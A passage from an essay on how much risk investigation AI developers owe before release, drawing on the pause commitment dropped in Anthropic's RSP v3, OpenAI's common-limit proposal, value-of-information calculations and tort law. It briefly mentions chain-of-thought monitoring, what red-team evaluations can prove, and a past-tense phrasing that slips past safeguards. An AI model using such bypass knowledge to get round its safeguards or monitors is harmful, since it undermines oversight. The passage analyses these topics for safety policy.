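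Vanderheiden goes further and says that the firm should not release the chemical until tests show that it is safe. The firm can meet this strict duty either by showing that the chemical is safe or by holding it back. Applied literally to general-purpose AI, the duty would forbid every release, since nobody knows how to show that such a model is safe in all its uses. The requirement to test before release does carry over to AI.

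### When rivals will not wait

A developer can accept all this and still say that it cannot hold back because its competitors won't. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Under it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company had in effect adopted a two-way duty, although for safeguards rather than investigation.

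The third version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. GovAI describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes a bolder claim from the policy, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic may still pause, but only if its leaders decide that two conditions are both met, one of which is that it has a significant lead over its competitors.

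In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and thezvi asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a better defence against the charge of bad faith than against the charge that the pledge was useless. Stopping hurts a developer mainly when competitors are close behind, so a pledge that lapses in that situation will rarely keep a developer from going ahead.

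"We can't pause because our rivals won't" conflates three claims: that the company is unable to pause, that a pause would achieve nothing, and that the losses would be too great.

The claim that a company can't pause on its own is false in any ordinary sense of "can". Companies often stop projects, and Anthropic itself delayed training in November 2026. A single company may well be unable to provide some safeguards. Protecting a model's weights from hackers working for a powerful state, for example, probably takes a government's help. But the old policy called for a pause precisely when the company couldn't provide the safeguards. One company can't make the whole industry pause, but it doesn't need to in order to keep its own untested model off the market, just as the shipowner in Clifford's example didn't need to keep every leaky ship in the country in port to hold back his own.

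How much one company's pause achieves depends on the kind of harm. Suppose five companies each have a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6 percent. If one company holds back, it falls to 7.8 percent, which is a real gain even though the other four carry on. But if the danger is that criminals will use a model to plan an attack, and any of the five would serve them equally well, withdrawing one changes almost nothing. Competition is therefore a much better excuse for releasing a model that others could misuse than for releasing one that may go wrong by itself. It is a poor excuse for not testing, because competitors' tests will not reveal faults peculiar to a company's own model.

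Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. This is a stronger claim than saying a lone pause would achieve nothing, so it needs more evidence. It holds only if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it, and if being at the front lets it improve how the others behave. Both could be true, but every developer has a motive to believe them about itself. Clifford thought nobody who wants to reach a particular conclusion can investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. Evidence that competitors had copied the company's safeguards would support the argument. The argument weakens each time the company relaxes its standards to keep its place, since those standards were the reason for wanting it in front.

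That leaves cost, which is probably what most companies mean. A pause can lose a developer customers, investors and staff. But a haulage firm that lets exhausted drivers onto the motorway can't defend itself by saying that its competitors do the same. We might sympathise with the firm and want a rule that bound every haulier, but we would still think it should let its drivers sleep. Because the company would bear the losses while other people bear the danger, it is badly placed to decide that the losses matter more.

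### Limits that bind everyone

If each company loses by slowing down alone, an obvious remedy is for them to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei was among them. The statement described the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone and said they did not yet have the means to coordinate. According to The Decoder, it did not call for a pause. In his essay, Amodei had already proposed a different common constraint, letting governments block models that failed independent testing. Such a rule would spread the burden of waiting across competitors, at least within one country.

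Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the statement. According to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he argued in September that companies had not solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep expanding their models at maximum speed. On 22 November he made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which uses a measure of how well a model predicts text.

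Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The average loss over a long text is the model's log-perplexity, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main set of test texts, and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, 0.99 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

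Below 0.8, OpenAI saw powerful new abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics, and Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, where the model is choosing between about two tokens. He does not know what those abilities will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks on a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

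An industry-wide limit makes every developer choose between investigating a system and holding it back. Such a limit suits unknown risks unusually well, because a developer can measure how close it is to the limit without having to list the harms beyond it.

The measure has problems, some of which Pachocki acknowledges. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies split text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and has a loss of 2.0 on it, a model that predicts the word equally well but splits it into two tokens has an average loss of 1.0 per token. He says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would avoid this problem.

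A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A company could therefore comply with a limit on perplexity and keep making its models more capable. This is presumably why Pachocki mentions other measurements, but he would have to specify them.

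Companies would also need to be able to check on one another. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* notes that OpenAI based its published figures on texts from its own internal code, which outsiders presumably can't use to repeat the measurement. It also found no report of any other developer agreeing to the proposal, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it.

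Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he judged it worthwhile. That was a small step compared with stopping a training run. A developer could give up even less by publicly promising to stop at a stated limit if named competitors promised the same and let outsiders check. It would have no obligation unless they accepted, so a developer that blames competitors for its haste but won't make this offer needs another justification.

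## What one more investigation is worth

A developer that must either investigate its model enough or hold it back needs to know how much investigation is enough. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives an exact answer for simple cases. The developer compares the cost of one more investigation with the value of information, which is how much better its decision would turn out, on average, with the findings than without them.

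Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes a woman who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units of enjoyment to her whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so she would stay in. Now suppose she can first ask whether it is raining. If it is, she stays in and gets 8. If it isn't, going out is worth 10 on average, so she goes. Asking raises her average from 8 to about 9.3, so the question is worth about 1.3 units.

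Even a true answer may still leave her worse off. If the day is windy, she hears that it isn't raining, goes out and gets 6. She would have got 8 if she hadn't asked. The value of information is an average over all the answers she might get, calculated before she knows which one it will be.

### Pricing an imperfect test

Most tests of an AI model can be wrong, so the calculation has to allow for missed flaws and false alarms. Suppose a model has a flaw with probability *p*. Releasing it with the flaw causes a loss *L*, and a fix that removes the flaw costs *F*. A test catches a share *s* of flaws and raises a false alarm on a share *f* of sound models.

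Without the test, the developer picks the cheaper of releasing, which costs *pL* on average, and fixing, which costs *F*. With the test, the chance of a positive result is *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the developer can choose again after each result:

- A positive result adds the smaller of *psL* (release) and *qF* (fix) to the average cost.
- A negative result adds the smaller of *p*(1 − *s*)*L* (release) and (1 − *q*)*F* (fix).

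The value of the test is the cost without it minus the sum of these two amounts.

This value can never be negative. The two release costs add up to *pL* and the two fixing costs add up to *F*, so choosing the cheaper option separately for each result can't cost more than choosing once for both. Someone who learns the result can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if information is free, a person who makes the choice with the best average outcome never expects to do worse by getting the information first, and expects to do better if it might change her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also reached it before Good, in an unpublished note.

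The proof assumes that the person revises her probabilities by the standard rules and that her choices do not affect the facts she is uncertain about. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim clearly false for this sort of reason. The usual reply, which Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, is that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. If so, Good's result survives but applies to few real investigations, since nearly all of them cost something.

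### A test for a $400 million flaw

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that would cause a $400 million loss, and a fix costs $30 million. Releasing the model unfixed costs $20 million on average, less than the fix, so without more information the developer should release it. But a $3 million test would catch 80 percent of flaws and raise false alarms on 10 percent of sound models.

Among 1,000 such models, 50 have the flaw, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 30 percent of the 135 flagged models have the flaw. Releasing a flagged model without fixing it would cost $118.5 million on average, so the $30 million fix is worthwhile. Of the 865 models that pass, only 10 have the flaw. Releasing a model that passes would cost about $4.6 million on average, so fixing it isn't worthwhile.

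The developer therefore fixes 135 of every 1,000 models and releases 10 flawed ones. Averaged over all 1,000 models, the fixes cost $4.05 million per model and the flawed releases cost $4 million, for a total of $8.05 million. Without the test, the average cost is $20 million. The test is therefore worth $11.95 million per model, or $8.95 million after subtracting its price.

Most of the alarms are false, but the test is still worth running because a needless fix costs much less than a missed flaw. A perfect test would lower the average cost to $1.5 million, because only the 5 percent of models that need the fix would get it, and it would be worth $18.5 million. No test for this flaw can be worth more than that, so a developer can reject any test that costs more, however accurate it is.

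### When the developer bears only part of the loss

Now suppose the flaw would still do $400 million of damage, but the developer would have to pay only $60 million of it. The developer would then lose $3 million on average by releasing the model untested, and it would weigh the test results very differently.

| | Chance of this result | Chance of a flaw | Average loss to everyone from release | Average loss to the developer from release | Cost of the fix |
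|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 5% | $20M | $3M | $30M |
| Positive result | 13.5% | 29.6% | $118.5M | $17.8M | $30M |
| Negative result | 86.5% | 1.2% | $4.6M | $0.7M | $30M |

The developer now saves money by releasing the model without fixing it, even after a positive result. Fixing the model is worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of a flaw is above 50 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the public. Even a positive result leaves the chance below 50 percent, so the test is worth nothing to the developer. A perfect test would be worth only $1.5 million to it. The actual test is still worth $11.95 million to the public.

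But the public gets that value only if somebody acts on the result. A law that made this developer run the test but still let the developer decide whether to release would waste $3 million. The law would also have to require the fix or let someone else block the release.

A developer might bear only part of the loss because it couldn't pay the rest. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. He gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions in losses. The company may build a plant it shouldn't, and may spend too little on safety.

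The largest AI developers could pay $400 million, so for them the gap must have another cause. Bengio and colleagues say that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) is an economic model of the decision to publish an AI system's weights. In it, a company can gain from publishing by spreading its technology or undercutting a competitor, while other people bear the harms of misuse. But a company that profits from keeping its system closed may restrict it more than is good for the public, because it doesn't count the defensive uses that other people lose.

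In the example, the developer would buy the test only if it expected to bear at least $176 million of the loss, or 44 percent. That threshold would fall to $141 million if a developer that ran the test and fixed every flagged model owed nothing for flaws the test missed. This illustrates Shavell's point that the problem is smaller when careful companies escape liability altogether. Even then, a developer that expected to pay only $60 million would skip the test.

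Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, discusses requiring companies to hold enough assets or insurance. Such requirements can give companies better reasons to reduce risk, but they may also shut out smaller firms whose work would have been worthwhile. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is, but otherwise it gives the company less reason to take care.

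Information can even have a negative value for a company. Suppose a court would punish a developer much more heavily for releasing a model with a flaw it knew about than for releasing one it never tested. A developer that means to release anyway is then better off not testing. Good's result doesn't rule this out, because learning of a flaw raises the penalty the developer may have to pay. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the result also fails in strategic situations, where what one party does changes how likely the possible states of the world are. The test is still worth just as much to the people the flaw would hurt, which gives courts a reason to treat a refusal to test at least as severely as a bad result that the company ignored.

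### When to stop

The rule is to keep investigating until the next unit of effort is worth less than it costs. Medical researchers have developed this rule in the most detail, because each extra patient in a trial costs money. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, subtract the cost of a study from the expected value of its data and recommend the sample size that maximises the difference. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, propose repeating the calculation during the trial. At each analysis, researchers estimate the net benefit of recruiting the next batch of patients and stop if it isn't above zero.

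Under the rule, the developer in the $400 million example should test once and then act on the result. Suppose the developer could buy the same test again, and the second run made its mistakes independently of the first. After a negative result, the chance of a flaw is 1.2 percent, and a second run would be worth about $460,000, far less than its $3 million price. After a positive result, a second run would be worth nothing, because even if it came out negative, the chance of a flaw would still be 8.6 percent, above the 7.5 percent at which the fix pays for itself.

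The calculation should also include delay. Dymock and colleagues count what patients gain or lose under the existing treatments while a trial goes on. If each week of delay cost $2 million, the $3 million test would be worth running only if the result arrived within about four and a half weeks. If that $2 million is sales the developer loses to a competitor, the loss to the public may be much smaller, because the customers still get a product.

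Applying the rule to one run at a time can lead a developer to reject testing that would be worthwhile over several runs. For example, a cheap, crude test might catch 60 percent of flaws and raise false alarms on 40 percent of sound models. One positive result raises the chance of a flaw from 5 to 7.3 percent, just short of the 7.5 percent needed to justify the fix, so a single run is worth nothing. Two positive results raise it to 10.6 percent, which does justify the fix, and the pair of runs is worth $2.1 million.

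The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worth nothing while a larger amount is worth a good deal. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that this depends on how one measures the amount. If the investigator always gets the most useful information available for a given amount, even the first small piece has some value. This is more reassuring for a developer that can design its own tests than for one that has to use existing ones. Either way, it is safer to estimate the value of a programme of tests as a whole. Dymock and colleagues make a similar allowance, since looking only one analysis ahead can understate the value of continuing a trial.

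A team with a fixed budget may not be able to run every test that is worth more than it costs. Suppose a safety team has $3 million left and two tests to choose from, each costing $3 million, one worth $11.95 million and the other $20 million. It should run the second, because running the first would mean giving up the $20 million test, a loss economists call an opportunity cost. Even the better choice leaves undone a test worth almost four times its cost.

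The budget determines how much the team can test, so the team only has to decide how to divide the effort among risks. But the undone test is evidence that whoever set the budget set it too low, unless the extra $3 million would have done even more good elsewhere. The stopping rule is a way to set the budget, so a developer that fixes the sum first and then reports that it tested as much as the budget allowed has not applied the rule.

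### Tests that could change nothing

A test has no value in this calculation if its result cannot change the decision. If a company will keep to its announced release date whatever the results, even thorough testing beforehand does not affect the release decision. A good question for any developer that cites its tests is what result would have led it to delay.

Some tests are too weak to change a decision. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift a person's belief. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 or to 1 in 200. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the evaluator's confidence in the higher rate should fall from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result should lower it only to about 44 percent.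 A developer that would have released the model at 50 percent is unlikely to change its decision at 44 percent.

More prompts help, but slowly. Kaur recommends a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a team of skilled attackers breaks through 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failed attack is about as informative as 4,400 clean prompts at the lower rates. If the team breaks through 90 percent of both kinds, its failure provides no information. This is a reason not to judge attackers by their success rate alone, although Kaur's percentages are illustrative, not measured from real teams.

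A test that couldn't affect the release may still be useful. A finding can change how the developer trains its next model, and Pettigrew shows how to include this in the test's value by averaging over the decisions a person might later face. He also allows for the value of having more accurate beliefs, apart from any decision. But a company that defends a test on these grounds isn't claiming that the test made the release safer.

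### Findings that other people could use

A developer that tests its own model will often learn something about other developers' models. The past-tense loophole, for instance, would interest any company whose safeguards might share it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment of the general point that information is worth more when it also serves another decision.

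Suppose five developers' models either all have the $400 million flaw or all lack it, and each developer would bear its own full loss. One test result is then worth $11.95 million to each developer, or almost $60 million in total. A $20 million test would be well worth buying for the group, but no developer would buy it alone, and each would prefer that another paid. Findings useful to others are therefore undersupplied even when every company is responsible for all the damage it does. The developers would do better to share the cost or have a public body pay.

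A similar problem arises between a company that supplies a model and the businesses that build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses such a market mathematically. In its analysis, the supplier may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit, while competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. That extra spending doesn't make up for the supplier's shortfall in risk inquiry, since businesses that build on a model can seldom examine it as closely as the company that trained it.

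Existing findings may not reach the people who need them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, says that companies conceal what they learn from investigating incidents because it could be used as evidence of negligence. The paper bases this claim on cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. It recommends disclosure requirements and a government database where companies could report incidents anonymously. Anonymity would remove some of the legal risk, but it wouldn't fund new investigations.

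### Where the calculation gives out

These calculations all assumed a 5 percent chance of a flaw, but for most AI risks nobody can defend such a figure. Kaur describes the underlying rates for the most catastrophic kinds of misuse as contested and largely unmeasured. This uncertainty matters less when the plausible range is narrow. The $3 million test is worth its price for any starting probability between about 2 and 24 percent. Below that range the flaw is too unlikely to be worth testing for, and above it the developer should go straight to the fix. But if one expert says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in 3, the calculation can't determine whether the developer should ignore the flaw, test for it or fix it.

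One response is to use a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one, and choose the option whose lowest average payoff across that range is highest. Pettigrew shows that this kind of caution, which seems natural for unknown risks, can be a reason to avoid finding out more. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know the odds of the bets they choose. Suppose someone offers to tell them, before they bet, whether the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, both choices come down to red against black, so a consistent answer must go against one of their original preferences. In the choice where that happens, they would pay not to be told.

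The calculation also covers only the possibilities that someone has thought of. A harm nobody has imagined has no estimated probability or size, so looking for it adds nothing to the total. By this method, letting people try strange phrasings for a month without a particular flaw in mind would never seem worthwhile. A developer could use experience to correct for this roughly. If earlier searches of this kind found a serious surprise about every ten weeks, the developer could assume a 10 percent chance of finding one in the next week. This works for surprises that resemble past ones, but not for a harm that would be the first of its kind.

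If the potential loss is large enough, the test is worth nothing. As the loss in the example rises from $400 million, the test first becomes more valuable, reaching about $20 million when the loss is $600 million. Its value then falls, and above $2.6 billion it is zero. At that point even a model that passes the test carries an average loss of more than $30 million, so the developer should pay for the fix whatever the result. Only a test that missed fewer flaws would be worth running. If no fix exists, the same reasoning supports holding the model back even if it passes the test.

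For the worst cases people discuss, the size of the loss dominates the calculation. If the loss were $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, a test that lowered its probability by one in a million would be worth $100 million, and a test that lowered it by one in a billion would be worth $100,000. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two reductions, so a developer could justify a large testing programme or none by picking one guess over the other.

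## The Hand formula as a test of how much to investigate

We can use decision theory to calculate a test's value only if someone can supply the probability of a flaw, and for most AI risks nobody can. Courts often know just as little, but after an accident a judge or jury must still decide whether the person responsible took enough care, and sometimes that means deciding whether he looked hard enough for the danger. The best-known American standard for such decisions is the Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L).

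### The barge without an attendant

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge called the Anna C. In January 1944 the barge was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, and five other barges outside it were held by its lines. A tug came to fetch a different barge nearby, and two men from the tug checked the lines between the Anna C and the pier and retied them to their satisfaction. The tug had moved only about 75 feet away when the lines failed. All six barges drifted down the river until the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge, which sank.

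Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later. The companies responsible for the tug argued that the barge's owner should therefore bear part of the loss.

Judge Learned Hand reviewed about a dozen earlier cases of absent bargees, the oldest from 1843, and found no general rule. He thought none was possible, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with place and time: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger. Against that danger, Hand weighed the burden of keeping a bargee aboard. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's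 prison", since a man has to go ashore at times.

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he ruled narrowly that, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. This bargee had made up his excuse. The owner lost a third of the damages for the sinking. It recovered all the damages for the collision, because the men who retied the lines would have ignored any protest from the bargee.

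A bargee on board would have found the hole and called for help, though he would not have kept the barges at the pier. The missing precaution was therefore a way to get information, which makes the case closer to risk inquiry than most accident cases. But everyone in the harbour knew that barges broke loose and that holed barges sank, so the owner knew what a bargee should look out for. AI developers often lack comparable knowledge of what to look for.

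### Counting the cost of finding out

Hand compared the burden with the whole expected loss, although a precaution seldom removes all of it. William Landes and Richard Posner, in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987), compare the extra cost of a precaution with the resulting reduction in expected loss, and count the cost of learning about a danger as part of the cost of avoiding it. On this approach, a landlord is not at fault for missing a crack in a beam if such cracks are very rare and only a $50,000 survey would have revealed it, but he is at fault if a glance at the ceiling would have been enough.

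A legal standard also affects whether companies investigate risks in the first place. Shavell studied this effect in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), and Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it does however careful it was, and this leads it to gather the right amount of information. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule.

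In a hypothetical example, a company is about to sell a glue, and there is a 10 percent chance that its fumes are poisonous and will cause $100 million in injuries. A safer recipe that removes the danger costs $20 million, and a test that always gives the right answer costs $5 million. Without the test, the company should keep the old recipe, because the new one costs more than the $10 million of harm it would prevent on average. With the test, the company changes the recipe only if the fumes are poisonous, and the average cost falls to $7 million, including the test. The test is therefore worth buying, but whether the company buys it depends on the rule it faces.

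| When the company pays | Average cost if it skips the test | Average cost if it tests | Its cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the glue injures someone (strict liability) | $10M | $7M | Test |
| Only if it knew of the danger and ignored it | $0 | $7M | Skip |
| If it failed to remove a danger that was there, known or not | $10M | $7M | Test |
| If it skipped a test that was worth its cost | $10M | $7M | Test |

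If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, it has an incentive to stay ignorant of them. For example, if it kept using an old recipe that harmed people, it would owe the victims nothing, because its decision was reasonable given what it knew.

Judging the company by the actual danger solves this problem but can lead the company to investigate too much. Suppose the safer recipe would prevent only $30 million of the $100 million in injuries. The test is then worth just $1 million to everyone combined. But it is worth $8 million to the company, because paying for the safer recipe meets the standard and frees the company from liability for the remaining injuries, so it will buy the $5 million test. Shavell and his colleague Louis Kaplow argued in another 1992 paper that a negligence rule can therefore give companies too much incentive to gather information.

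If a company pays only when it skipped a test that was worth its cost, it has the right incentive in both versions of the example. This suggests a way to extend the Hand formula to inquiry. A company is negligent in not investigating if the cost of the inquiry, *I*, is less than the value of the information it would provide, *V*. In the original example *I* is $5 million and *V* is $8 million, so the company should have investigated.

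### The duty to test a product

American courts had imposed something like this duty on manufacturers well before Shavell's paper. The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1973. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years. Before his case came to trial, he died of a cancer that asbestos causes. The manufacturers said they had not known of the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s.

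The court upheld the verdict against them. It held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant keeping up with the scientific literature. They must also test their products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". Decades earlier, medical writers had described the disease that asbestos dust causes. Researchers had also suggested a limit for dust in the air. No manufacturer had tested the effects of its products on the workers who used them, or tried to find out whether those workers were breathing more dust than the limit. Measuring the dust would have taken little more than a dust gauge and a few visits to building sites.

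The verdict was formally based on strict liability for failing to warn. But the court decided which dangers the makers should have warned about by considering what reasonable foresight would have revealed, which is very close to a negligence test.

Under the expert standard, an AI developer couldn't use the common excuse that its own staff had missed a paper, once researchers had published a way round a type of safeguard, such as putting the request in the past tense. The duty to test also covers dangers that nobody has published, but the court's phrase provides less guidance there. A developer that does not yet know how dangerous its model is cannot easily tell how much research would be commensurate with the danger.

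Proving the breach is a separate obstacle. Many American courts do not treat a failure to test as a claim of its own, so the victim must show that the missing test would have led to a warning or a safer design. Asbestos victims could show this easily because others had done the research. Someone injured by an AI model would have to prove what an evaluation that nobody ran would have found, and a developer that ran fewer evaluations would leave less evidence.

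### Common practice and lack of money

A developer might answer that it tested as much as its competitors did. Hand had rejected that kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 lost two of the barges in a gale. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug company supplied them. Hand held the tugs' owners liable all the same, because a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution that it plainly ought to take. A working receiver, like a bargee on board, would have given early warning of danger.

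Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use this ruling to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. If courts go by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice, a plaintiff can cite a document such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, even though no law requires companies to follow it. A plaintiff could also cite the 20 days that several evaluation organisations recommend for an independent evaluation against a developer that allowed four days. However, a standard is only evidence of what is reasonable. Under the ruling, a developer that followed every published standard might still be liable if those standards were out of date.

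Posner later limited the principle. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) quotes him as saying that it is sound when the victims are strangers to the industry, but that customers are in a different position. A company that endangers its customers may lose them or have to charge less, so the market sets a standard that reflects their wishes. This distinction only partly fits AI. People whose hospital loses its computers to an attack are strangers to the developer, and the market does not reflect their wishes. People who take medical advice from a chatbot are customers, but they can hardly pay more for a well-tested model if they cannot recognise one. Hand was not wholly consistent about custom either. In the Anna C case, he left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night and allowed that the custom of the harbour might settle it.

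Lack of money is generally an even weaker defense than custom. American courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person, and do not lower the standard because he is poor. A driver who can't afford to repair his brakes has to leave the car at home. One economic reason is that a test takes the same skilled labor and computing power whoever pays for it, and the people it protects are no less vulnerable when the developer is short of cash. A small developer may still owe less testing than a large one, but only because fewer people use its model and a failure would do less damage.

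English and Commonwealth courts make an exception for people who did not choose the hazard. In *Goldman v. Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tree on an Australian farm. The farmer had it cut down but left it to burn itself out, and when the wind rose the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The judges held that because he had not chosen the hazard, he owed only what could reasonably be expected of someone in his circumstances, including his means. They still held him liable, because he could easily have put the fire out with water. A developer that trains a model has chosen the hazard, so it cannot claim the same allowance. If courts did consider wealth, they might hold the largest AI companies to a higher standard.

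### The probability that only the inquiry can supply

The serious difficulty with using the formula for inquiry is that P, the probability of harm, is what the inquiry is supposed to reveal. Hand knew roughly how often barges broke loose, but a developer tests a model because it does not know how likely a flaw is, and the value of testing depends on that likelihood.

In the example of the $400 million flaw, the $3 million test is worth its cost only if the chance of a flaw is at least about 2 percent. If some experts put the chance at 0.1 percent and others at 10 percent, the formula can't be used to decide whether to run the test until somebody decides which experts to believe, and the obvious way to decide that is to run the test.

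In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand wrote that statistics on the probability of an injury are never available and that attempts to calculate negligence are illusory. He thought the formula useful, if at all, for drawing attention to whichever of the three factors matters most in a case. Used this way, it still settles many disputes about inquiry. Checking a new model against published methods of bypassing safeguards costs very little, and measuring the dust on building sites would have cost asbestos makers very little, so even a vague idea of P is enough to show that skipping these checks was unreasonable. The formula settles far fewer disputes about expensive tests for speculative harms, which are the tests developers are most likely to say they can't afford.

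Defenders of the calculation can also reply that one can weigh the disagreement among experts. Someone who thinks there is a 19 percent chance that the pessimists are right should put the overall chance of a flaw at about 2 percent and buy the test. Someone who thinks the pessimists are less likely to be right should not. This narrows the question, but a jury would have no principled way to choose between 15 percent and 25 percent.

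A better fix is to split the duty into two steps. The developer first runs an inexpensive check, and has to run the full test only if the check finds a warning sign. Suppose an expert can probe the model for a few days at a cost of $200,000. She has a 90% chance of noticing something worrying if the pessimists are right about models of this kind, and a 10% chance if the optimists are right.

A developer that gives the pessimists only a 10 percent chance of being right puts the chance of a flaw at about 1.1 percent, which is too low to justify buying the $3 million test straight away. But it should pay for the cheap look. The expert has an 18 percent chance of finding something worrying, and if she does, the chance of a flaw rises to about 5 percent, where the full test saves $9.1 million after its own price. The cheap look is therefore worth about $1.6 million, eight times its price, and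 would still pay for itself if the developer gave the pessimists only a 3.5 percent chance.

So courts can apply a two-step rule with much less agreement about P. The rule also suggests that if a developer skipped the cheap look, a court could fairly assume that the look would have turned something up, since the developer could have prevented the doubt for $200,000. The asbestos makers were in much the same position, because the warnings were already in the medical journals.

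Some circularity remains after this repair. Someone has to estimate how well an inexpensive check separates dangerous models from safe ones, and there is little experience with new kinds of harm. The calculation also still omits harms that nobody has yet imagined.

Teitelbaum finds an advantage for negligence even there. He studies "unawareness", where people have not yet conceived of a danger, such as a new disease or a link between a product and an injury. After the first accident, any lawsuit makes the danger known. But in a negligence case the court must also set the standard of care, from which everyone else can infer how likely the court now thinks the harm is. Under strict liability they would have to find that out at their own expense. The argument works well for harms that occur as a series of small accidents, because the first victims' case can protect later ones. It doesn't help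 with a harm that is catastrophic the first time, and a case settled privately sets no standard.

### Lost revenue and losses too large to pay

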